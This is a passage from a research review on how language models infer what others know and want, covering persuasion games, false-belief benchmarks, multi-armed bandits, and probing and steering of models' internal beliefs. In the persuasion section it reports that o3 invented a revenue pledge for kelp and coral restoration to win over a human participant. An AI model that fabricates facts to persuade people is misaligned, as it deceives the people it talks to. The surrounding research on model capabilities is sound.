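Against the program, both models far outperformed people when they could see the target's knowledge and preferences, but did worse than people when they had to find them out. They did worse mainly because they started arguing before learning what the target knew and wanted. When this information was hidden, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5 and asked more questions. In one published dialogue, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up AI development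 and raising public trust. It didn't ask how the target felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and the target disliked both.

Moore and colleagues also changed the instructions to see what o1-preview was missing. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help much. Showing it an example of a well-played game raised its success in the hidden condition from about 20% to 60%. Making it choose on every turn between asking and disclosing raised success to 80%. Each variant had only 20 games, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the target's answers once something prompted it to ask. The models that weren't trained for reasoning also asked more questions in these variants, but they didn't win more often.

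The results were different when the targets were human. When the target's preferences were hidden, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although its leads of 17 and 6 points were not statistically significant. When the preferences were shown, it significantly outperformed them. The samples are small (the 94% comes from 18 games), partly because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match their stated preferences.

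When persuading human targets, o3 also used information that wasn't in the game. While promoting an ocean energy project, it told one participant that 2% of the revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. o3 had made this up, since the game specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not change energy production, marine health and local income. The participant chose the proposal o3 was promoting.

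### What success and failure are evidence of

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuading people is not evidence of an advanced theory of mind. Their logic is sound, because success is evidence of a model of the target only if persuaders without such a model usually fail. But in the hidden condition with role-playing targets, o3 won about half its games while asking an average of 0.4 questions. The researchers also calculated that the program, after hearing the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games.

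However, that 2% makes o3 look more dependent on rhetoric than it was. The program always broke ties against the persuader, whereas a human target could agree to a proposal that left them no worse off. The role-players almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, and in 19% of games they made a better one. They also volunteered information, so o3 could learn about them without asking.

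A better test is whether knowing about the listener improves a persuader's results. In the UK political study, it barely did. In the game with people's own preferences, o3 won 94% of the time with the survey answers and 43% without them, but this difference is no longer significant when the analysis includes the excluded games. There is only weak evidence that o3 persuades people by modelling them.

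Failure in the hidden condition needs to be interpreted with the same caution, because the condition tests planning and memory as well as theory of mind, and it penalises a persuader who expects the cooperation that normal conversation provides. o3 also dates from April 2025, and a newer model might well ask questions first. The result does show that o3 could calculate the right disclosures from a description of the target but did not reliably obtain that description itself.

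People did not model their targets much either when they could avoid it. With role-playing targets and hidden preferences, human persuaders disclosed facts that would have won over the program in only 2% of games, the same as for o3. Unlike o3, people had shown in games against the program that they could find out what a target wanted when they needed to.

This suggests a defence of o3. Finding out what someone wants takes time and may annoy them, so a message that works on most people can be the rational choice. Suppose a general message persuades 50% of listeners and a tailored one persuades 60%, but one listener in five walks away when questioned. Asking first then succeeds 48% of the time (0.8 × 60%), so the general message is better. A political campaign that talks to thousands of strangers probably faces a similar tradeoff.

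The reply doesn't justify o3's play against the program. Random disclosure wins at most 7.5% of those games, while a persuader who knows the target's state can always win. Asking questions would therefore be the better strategy even if the program quit on nine out of ten questioners, and it never quit. With human role-players, o3 also didn't seem to be weighing the downside of asking questions, since it asked 2.2 per game when it could already see the answers and 0.4 when it could not.

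## Inferring what others know and want

The persuaders in those experiments could often win without learning anything about their listener. To measure inference separately, researchers need tasks in which the right answer depends on what someone else knows. Psychologists designed one such task, the false-belief test, in the 1980s, and most tests of theory of mind in language models derive from it.

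### Why a correct answer on a familiar story proves little

The story of Sally and her marble works as a test because the right answer is the basket but the marble is in the box, so a child who just reports where the marble is will fail. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), children develop a theory of mind between the ages of about four and six. A related test, the Smarties task, uses a sweets box that turns out to contain pencils. The child has to say what someone who has seen only the closed box would expect to find inside.

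GPT-4 passes the original Sally test. But psychologists have retold that story so often that a model could have memorized the answer, and small changes to such stories cause errors. In one variation by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, a container has a misleading label but is transparent, so the character can see what it holds. *Understanding Large Language Models* suggests a possible explanation for the error that has nothing to do with beliefs: a model that has only read about transparent bags may not work out that people can see through them. That's fair, but if a model can fail for reasons unrelated to belief, it can probably pass for such reasons too.

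In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also fitted poorly with its inferences about what they were thinking.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internals of a mid-sized open model to see how it gets the stories right. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. A belief can differ in this way, but so can a photograph taken before somebody moved the furniture. The researchers leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. A general detector of outdated information would be useful for strategic reasoning, but it wouldn't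 predict what a person with outdated information will do next.

### From knowing what Mary knows to predicting what she does

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested that next step with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (mental state)
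2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (behaviour)
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (judgment)

The stories leave out words such as "sees" and "believes" because these might signal that beliefs matter. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The table includes results the researchers added later for newer models.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
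|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model is making the same mistake repeatedly. One published answer suggests that the mistake is attributing the model's own information to people who lack it. In the question, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because offering to help would be dangerous, even though the neighbour could not see the snake.

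The judgment question is weaker evidence than the behaviour question because "reasonable" is ambiguous. Buying the moldy chips was reasonable given what Mary knew, but it was still a bad purchase. The behaviour question is not ambiguous in this way, and it bears directly on Maloo's second premise. The models mispredict what people do even though the prompt contains every relevant fact.

But the models seem to have most of the knowledge they need. When Gu and colleagues added the mental-state question and the model's own answer to the prompt, accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o. General advice to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference (68.9% and 47.3%). So the models could use the fact that Mary is unaware of the mold when it was in the prompt, but the general advice did not make them retrieve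 it.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in small open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on behaviour questions from 28.9% to 63.2%. An answered example did about as well (66.0%), but it lowered the model's accuracy on judgment questions from 26.2% to 14.0%, so help with one use of a belief did not carry over to another. The size of the gap also depends on the testing procedure. Gu and colleagues had measured the same model's accuracy at 38.5% on the same behaviour questions and 54.6% on judgment.

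### What the eavesdropper can work out

Unlike a story, the board game used in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) has an opponent. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, for example (1) star, (2) jazz, (3) thunder and (4) plane. Each turn, Alice draws a secret code such as 2-3-4 and gives one public hint per digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, who doesn't know the keywords, both try to recover the code from the hints.

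After each turn the players reveal the code, so Eve learns that "Zeus" belonged to number 3. If "lightning" comes up later, she can guess 3 again without having seen the word "thunder". Eve wins if she guesses correctly twice or Bob guesses wrong twice. Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to Bob, who knows the keywords, but obscure to Eve, who has only the earlier hints and codes.

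To test whether models could take Eve's viewpoint, the researchers had each model play Alice, give its hints, and then predict what Eve would guess. All the models except Llama 3.1-70B, the oldest of the large ones, predicted that Eve would find the code almost every time, but she found it on only about 52% of turns. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve does not know the keywords didn't fix the problem. A model that expected Eve to succeed should also have chosen different hints.

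The models that made this error included reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, which is why Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer models were worse at this than an older one. Llama avoided this blatant error, but that does not necessarily mean it understood Eve well, and it was less accurate than the others at predicting her actual guess. However, the accuracy score rewards the error that the test is meant to catch, because a model that always answers with the true code will be right about 52% of the time without considering Eve at all.

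The researchers also recorded ten games between human pairs and an AI Eve, then replayed the human hints to models. As eavesdroppers, the best two models cut the human pairs' win rate to 20%. A simple program that only compares word similarity did equally well, so catching hints requires little insight into Alice. As Bob, who has to understand what Alice meant, the human partners won 40% of games and the best model won 17%. Ten games is a small sample, and Alice had written her hints for a person.

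### Predicting the next move

*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well fifteen models that can read images predict other players' next actions in ten games, with 400 test cases per game. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average accuracy of 46.6%. Accuracy differed widely between games, partly because some offer many more possible moves than others.

| Game | Random guessing | o3 |
|---|---|---|
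| Hanabi (cooperative card game) | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Breakthrough (board game) | 4.2% | 29.0% |
| Kuhn poker | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| Pong (video game) | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| Average of all ten | 23.0% | 46.6% |

On average, o3 got about 31% of the way from chance to perfect prediction. Some of its errors had nothing to do with other players. In Pong, where it did worse than chance, it correctly identified only 64.6% of the basic elements on the screen. In poker, it correctly identified 99.1% of the elements on the screen but still did only moderately better than a coin toss.

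Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own. Xu and colleagues report that models often predicted a partner's move as if the partner could see their own cards. GPT-4o made the same mistake about Emily's neighbour, as did most of the models that played Alice in Decrypto. In all three cases, the model attributed its own private information to someone who lacked it.

Later models are better at working out how an opponent plays from a record of moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and 184 people played rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned at different depths. The simplest did not model its opponent, the second predicted the opponent's move, and the third also allowed for the opponent predicting its own move. GPT-5 adjusted to each program and outperformed the people.

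The same researchers used a second game, in which the participant is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round. When prompted to predict the employer's choice first, it averaged 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human average. Its predictions were better than chance, but the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4 points even though that model's predictions were worse than chance. Some of the benefit may have come from no longer repeating the same move, since groups that changed their choice more often earned more.

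### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) uses a false-belief test, NCP-ExploreToM, in which the model must give someone a false belief without talking to them, rather than read how the belief arose. The test takes place in a simulated building. The model can move people, including itself, into and out of rooms; move objects between rooms and into or out of containers; and change properties such as a laptop's charge.

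The other characters go where the model sends them and otherwise only watch. Characters see everything that happens in their own room and nothing elsewhere. They can't see inside a container, so they know what it holds only if they watched the object go in.

The instructions for human participants include a simple example. The goal has three parts: Olivia believes that the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. Everyone and everything starts in one room, and the player must be in the same room as an object to move it. With every move written out, a solution looks like this:

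| Move | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia believes it is |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Starting room | Starting room |
| 1. Send Olivia to the break room | Starting room | Starting room |
| 2. Move the laptop to the break room | Break room | Break room |
| 3. Enter the break room | Break room | Break room |
| 4. Send Olivia to the cafeteria | Break room | Break room |
| 5. Move the laptop to reception | Reception | Break room |

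Only the last move makes Olivia's belief false. The player can't swap moves 4 and 5, because Olivia would then see the laptop leave. Olivia must also stay out of reception afterwards, since anyone who enters a room sees what is in it.

Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam believe that Olivia believes something. They also combine up to three basic goals, which must all hold at the end. The researchers wrote 120 goals and set each one in five places (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception), making 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involve at least one false belief.

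Each task also has a question-and-answer version. The model reads a story in which the goal is achieved, then answers one question about each part of the goal: where Olivia is, where the laptop is and where Olivia believes it is. It passes only if every answer is right. This version therefore covers the same beliefs but doesn't require the model to plan.

Forty people did the acting version with a drag-and-drop display, 15 tasks each. These are the pass rates, calculated from the published figures:

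| | False beliefs, acting | False beliefs, questions | True beliefs, acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| People | 55% | not tested | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% | 86% |

The two Haiku models, which are small and old, passed most of the true-belief tasks and almost none of the others. A player can give someone a true belief just by letting them watch, which apparently takes little understanding of what that person knows, so the false-belief tasks are more informative.

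GPT-5 was the only model that beat the human group on those, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was statistically level with the human group. The people were online workers paid about £9 an hour who had passed two practice tasks and had one attempt at each task, so this is not a comparison with skilled or highly motivated planners. The models worked from text only, whereas the researchers switched people to the drag-and-drop display because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot.

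### The cost of having to act

Three of the models answered questions about false beliefs well but did much worse when they had to create those beliefs. Slater and colleagues estimate that having to act cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success (passes divided by failures) to about an eighth. In the raw counts, its odds fell to about a fifth, from 4.2 when answering (355 passes and 85 failures) to 0.9 when acting (209 passes and 231 failures). The two figures differ partly because the estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for the size and setting of the goal and assumes the same extra penalty for false-belief actions in every model.

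GPT-5 had no significant drop. It passed 350 of the 440 tasks by acting and 338 by answering (p = 0.33). The individual tasks are more surprising than the totals, because 74 times it created the right beliefs but failed the questions about them. To measure how well failure on the questions predicts failure in acting, the researchers use

lift = [P(fails acting | fails questions) − P(fails acting)] / [1 − P(fails acting)]

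A lift of 0 means that a model's answers to the questions don't help predict which acting tasks it will fail, and a lift of 1 means that it failed every acting task whose questions it had failed. Sonnet's lift is 0.36. GPT-5's is only 0.09, because it failed 27% of the acting tasks whose questions it had failed, compared with 20% of all acting tasks. GPT-5's answers to questions about beliefs are therefore a poor guide to which tasks it can carry out.

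Slater and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that models with more training as agents may handle a problem better when it is presented as a task. Another possible reason is that a player who acts can choose a short, tidy plan, while the questions are about a story that someone else has laid out.

GPT-5's pass rate also varied more between the five settings than people's did, although the settings differed only in the names of people, places and things. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-5 relies more on verbal associations than people do. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-5 varied by roughly as much as chance alone would produce. With 88 false-belief tasks per setting, a player who passes 80% of independent tasks would vary by about four points between settings.

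### Is the gap permanent?

GPT-5's result shows that a model can answer questions about beliefs and act on beliefs equally well, so a gap between the two is not inherent to language models. But GPT-5 still had a large gap in SimpleToM, where it recognised that a character was unaware of something 98.5% of the time but correctly predicted the resulting behaviour only 64.4% of the time.

The prompts may explain the difference. A goal in NCP-ExploreToM states that Olivia must believe something, so GPT-5 doesn't have to infer that her beliefs matter. SimpleToM deliberately leaves this unstated, and reminders removed most of the errors in the models Gu and colleagues tested them on. This fits Maloo's suggestion that the hard step is detecting what kind of situation it is. The characters in NCP-ExploreToM also have no aims and obey every instruction, so the model doesn't have to infer what they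 want, and information about what they have seen is available to it from the start. This resembles the version of Moore and colleagues' persuasion game that showed the target's knowledge and preferences on screen, in which the reasoning models also outperformed people.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on tasks in which nobody points out whose beliefs matter. Two or more agents share a simulated house. Each has private information, cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs on, while only its partner can reach the cabinet. The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when every agent had all the information, so failures should come mainly from mishandling who knows what.

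On single attempts, GPT-5.4 completed 3.3% of the harder half of the tasks and correctly answered 44.2% of direct questions about what the other models knew. That gap is wide, but the researchers generated these tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed to complete, which lowers the completion score by design. Across all models, the average score on the questions was 45%, and no model succeeded in all three of its attempts at any of the harder tasks. Those two results aren't comparable, because the first is an average over single attempts and the second counts only tasks completed on all three attempts.

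On the standard half, which leaned on such failures slightly less, the gap is not consistent:

| Model | Completed the task | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% |

Both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions, GPT-5.4 did equally badly at both, and only o3 showed the familiar pattern of answering better than it acted. Newer models are not reliably better here either, since GPT-5.4 completed far fewer tasks than Gemini Flash.

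In most of the failures, an agent seems not to have noticed what a partner needed. In one, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed the check that keeps coordination advice out of the agents' private instructions, the pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

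## From a correct belief to the right action

A player can make a wrong move despite having a correct belief about its opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player who keeps losing to an opponent who favors rock may have missed the pattern, or may have noticed it and played scissors anyway. More information about the opponent helps only a player who missed the pattern. Some models showed signs of this problem in the theory-of-mind tests when they described a character's beliefs correctly but still chose badly. To measure the problem, researchers have to work out what a correct belief would have been worth to the player.

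Two terms describe the failure to turn a correct belief into the right action. A knowing-doing gap occurs when a model's written reasoning identifies the right action but the model takes another. A belief-action gap occurs when a model holds or reports information that implies a better action than the one it takes, even if it never wrote down the better action.

### Right reasoning, wrong button

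In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a classic problem called the multi-armed bandit to measure the knowing-doing gap, which also appears in poker. An agent has 50 presses to divide among several coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward that varies around that button's average, which the agent can't see. Pressing the best button so far gives a decent reward, but an untried button might be better.

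A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this tradeoff by giving every button a score:

score(a) = average reward from a + α √(log t / N(a))

Here t is the number of presses so far, N(a) is the number of times button a has been pressed, and α sets the weight the algorithm gives to exploring. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once. Suppose the rewards so far are 1.41 for green, 0.45 for red and −1.91 for blue, while yellow and orange are untried. UCB presses yellow or orange, but a greedy player presses green again.

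The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if the top-scoring button in the model's calculation was the true one. This happened in 87% of decisions according to the main text and 89% according to an appendix, while the published chart adds up to 90%:

| | Greedy button | Right button | Another button |
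|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When its reasoning was correct, Gemma pressed the right button only about 24% of the time. Most of its mistakes were failures to try a new button. The researchers defined the greedy button as the one with the highest score among those already tried, so it can differ from the right button only while some button is untried. In nearly two thirds of the correct calculations, the right move was to try a new button, but Gemma pressed one it had already tried. When the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, results improved a lot, and the 27B model came close to UCB.

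Schmied and colleagues then gave two smaller Gemma models, 2B and 9B, outcome-based training on the rewards from the buttons. The training reduced both models' regret, which is the reward lost compared with always pressing the best button. The 2B model also tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. Adding a training bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. The 2B model also improved at tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random, and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program.

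The evidence that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap itself is mostly indirect, because the researchers measured that gap in the 27B model but trained the smaller ones. Lower regret also doesn't prove that a model explores better. Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Greedy Wins* that models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by favouring buttons that had already given high rewards. In the 2026 version of their work, Schmied and colleagues found similar greediness in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models but left frontier models to future research.

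### Reading a belief from a model's activity

Gemma's written calculations made its failure easy to see. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for information that models had not written down. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their internal activity. The models played three games.

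| Game | How it works | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-by-two game | Two players choose A or B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. Both see the payoffs and all past choices. | How likely the opponent is to choose A |
| Generalized Kuhn poker | Three players each get one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card still in play wins. | Another player's card |
| The Chameleon | Four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, which one of them (the chameleon) doesn't know. They then vote on who the chameleon is. | The secret word, or who the chameleon is |

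Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe estimates a hidden state from these numbers with the formula Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, W is a table of weights and b is a set of constants. The researchers recorded activations just before the model named its action in thousands of games where they knew the hidden state, then adjusted W and b to fit the estimates to the known states. They left the language model unchanged and tested the probe on games it had not been trained on.

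For comparison, the researchers gave each model the same record of the game and asked it direct questions, such as which card the other player was most likely to hold. The probe's estimate (the "internal belief") was more accurate than the model's answer in four of five cases: the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The exception was the secret word. The researchers decided against an ordinary probe there and used a cruder method, because secret words, unlike numbered cards, have no natural order.

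This comparison favours the probe, which learned from thousands of solved examples, while the model had to answer without any. The probe might also be working out the hidden state on its own from game facts stored in the activations. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple formula on the raw record of the game. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, since that mostly requires counting past As and Bs, but it did no better than chance at estimating the Nash equilibrium. Llama must therefore have computed something about the equilibrium that a weighted sum of the raw facts can't provide.

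The researchers also changed the action labels, moved information around in the prompt and recast the two-by-two game as a business decision by a chief executive. Internal beliefs, as measured by a probe, generally remained more accurate than stated ones. This was also true in most tests with Qwen3 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, so preference tuning is probably not the main cause of the gap.

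### A two-by-two game, worked through

Numbers from two of the researchers' prompts can show how a belief should change and what a player should do with it. Suppose the opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays A 63% of the time. The player's payoffs are as follows:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Player plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

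The best response to a belief b is

BR(b) = arg maxₐ Σ b(a′) u(a, a′)

Here u(a, a′) is the player's payoff from action a when the opponent plays a′. With these payoffs, B is better whenever the opponent is more than about 50.5% likely to play A.

The player starts out thinking both types are equally likely. Each time the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of type 2 by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Each B multiplies them by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51.

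| Opponent's moves so far | Chance of type 2 | Chance of A next | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45.5% | 6.64 | 6.16 | A |
| A | 69% | 52.2% | 6.28 | 6.45 | B |
| A, A | 84% | 57.2% | 6.01 | 6.66 | B |
| A, A, B | 72% | 53.3% | 6.22 | 6.49 | B |
| A, A, B, B | 57% | 48.0% | 6.51 | 6.27 | A |

Whether a model's beliefs follow this rule can be checked round by round. If the opponent plays x, the ideal change in the logarithm of the odds is

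Λ = log [π₂(x) / π₁(x)]

where π₁(x) and π₂(x) are the probabilities that each type would play x. In this example, Λ is about +0.81 for an A and −0.67 for a B. The actual change in round t is

Δ = log [bₜ(2) / bₜ(1)] − log [bₜ₋₁(2) / bₜ₋₁(1)]

where bₜ(1) and bₜ(2) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two types after round t. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between Δ and Λ across many games in the same round. A correlation ignores size, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also measured the slope of Δ against Λ, which would be 0.5 for that model.

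In early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than stated ones. But the internal beliefs' coherence fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the two-by-two game and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope started near 1 and then dropped, meaning the model reacted less and less to new evidence.

After 14 rounds, a probe on Llama's activations also learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in the middle. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between. This is a conjecture, because they measured how easily a probe could read each move, not how much each move affected Llama's play.

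### How much better the models could have played

To measure how much the unused information could have helped, the researchers compared each model's expected payoff with what it would have earned by best-responding to its own decoded belief. In 1,000 two-by-two games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10, the best response earned more about 95% of the time.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama's play scored 34.4. The best response to the decoded belief would have scored about 97.5, closing 96.2% of the remaining gap.

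The models' play was a set of probabilities, so the best response earned more even in games where a model favored the right action but gave the other one some chance. The 95% includes those games, so it is not the rate at which the models chose the wrong action. The average payoff gap remained when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

In half of all games drawn this way, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In an example from the researchers' own prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9, while A yields only 4.2 or 4.4. Given how the researchers drew the payoffs and strategies, a player who ignored the history and assumed that the opponent tosses a coin would score about 87 on the same scale. Llama could therefore make up roughly four fifths of its shortfall without learning anything about the opponent, just by comparing the payoffs printed in the prompt.

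The models' preference for the letter A explains some of the bad play. They often gave the best response to the decoded belief a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. After the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favoured the option labelled A, regardless of its position in the list.

The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the letter bias, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. We would expect this if the models were bad at comparing payoffs, because a better belief is of little use to a player who can't work out which action has the highest expected payoff.

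The prompt may also have misled the models. They were told that the other player wanted to maximise its payoff and might adapt, but it was following a fixed random strategy. A player who believed the prompt might reasonably have relied less on past moves.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use in its decisions. To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues changed the models' activations, a method called steering. For example, they pushed Llama's activations in the direction the probe associated with a different opponent's strategy, and checked whether Llama then played more like it did against an opponent who really had that strategy. In the two-by-two game, steering worked in around 70% of trials across the models, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, it worked no better than chance for gpt-oss. The decoded beliefs therefore have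 some influence on what the models do, but not much.

The researchers reply that their payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering, since the information was there when the model chose and would have supported a better choice. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the model chose badly. The model may form an estimate of the opponent and then fail to use it, or it may never produce one in a form that its later layers use. Training might fix either problem, but a developer who wanted to repair the model directly would need to know which problem it had.

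Another experiment suggests that good play doesn't always go through a belief that the probe can read. The researchers made it progressively harder to identify the opponent's type:

- In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's strategy.
- In the middle version, each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds.
- In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to work out the strategies from those.

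The probe's accuracy with the larger models fell from above 75% in the easiest version to below 65% in the middle one, and was sometimes close to chance in the hardest. Yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the hardest version, more often than in the easiest. The researchers suggest that the extra information in the easier versions' prompts distracted the models. It may also be that the hardest version often had no wrong answer, because the opponents apparently played equilibrium strategies, and when an opponent's equilibrium strategy is mixed, both of the other player's actions are equally good.

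### What written reasoning changes

The biggest limit on these results is that the prompts told the model to answer with a single letter and nothing else. People rarely use an assistant that way for important decisions. All three models also had under 100 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

An appendix partly addresses this gap by testing GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first. Their makers don't give access to activations, so Sobotka and colleagues could test only stated beliefs. The two reasoning models' stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost all cases. The letter bias mostly disappeared, although GPT-5.4 mini still favoured B. Coherence with Bayes' rule still declined over the rounds, but more slowly in the reasoning models.

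The researchers report the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so how much the reasoning models still lose by not acting on their beliefs is unknown. Best-responding to its own stated belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in just 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. So even a newer model that doesn't reason in writing has nearly closed the gap between belief and action in the simplest games, but the gap is wider with a third action.

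Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared the same model before and after reasoning. They put gpt-oss 20B in a small maze, drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The maze has no opponent, and the model could see all of it. Over 200 attempts the model made 3,194 moves, and the researchers also recorded which move it would have made without reasoning. They define the belief-action gap as

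R = maxₐ′ E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

where a is the move the model made, a′ is any move it could have made, and g is how much the model seems to value a state, estimated from its own choices. E is an average over where the model might be in the maze, according to a probe. R is zero when no other move looks better by the model's own estimated values.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the probe's accuracy at identifying the model's exact square in the maze also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. Any effect reasoning had on the choice of move therefore did not come from making the model's position easier for the probe to read.

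The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers estimated g separately before and after reasoning, so the two figures may not be on the same scale. The estimates were also poor, predicting only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Three cases are more direct evidence of a gap. In each, the model walked into a wall but correctly answered that the direction was blocked when the researchers asked about it separately. These cases were picked for illustration, so they don't show how often this happens.

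Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, usually hundreds of tokens before the model stated a decision. The model rarely corrected a belief when it changed its preferred move. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in whether it answered basic questions about the maze correctly.

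The text still had a strong effect on the move. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different position, it usually chose the move that suited the other position. When they added one sentence declaring the second-choice move correct, the model always switched if its confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that confidence was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Steering the activations toward a chosen move worked 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push. Sobotka and colleagues likewise found, when they wrote beliefs into the prompt, that models respond more to written text than to information a probe can find.

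### Correct diagnoses and expensive responses

Newer models that explain their decisions in writing can still act badly after diagnosing a problem correctly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed stock for a simulated electronics importer. Every week for 26 weeks, the model read a report, ordered goods and wrote down its diagnosis of the situation. Six hidden factors, including demand, the supplier and port congestion, could cause problems, and the model had to infer them from noisy signs such as ships' waiting times.

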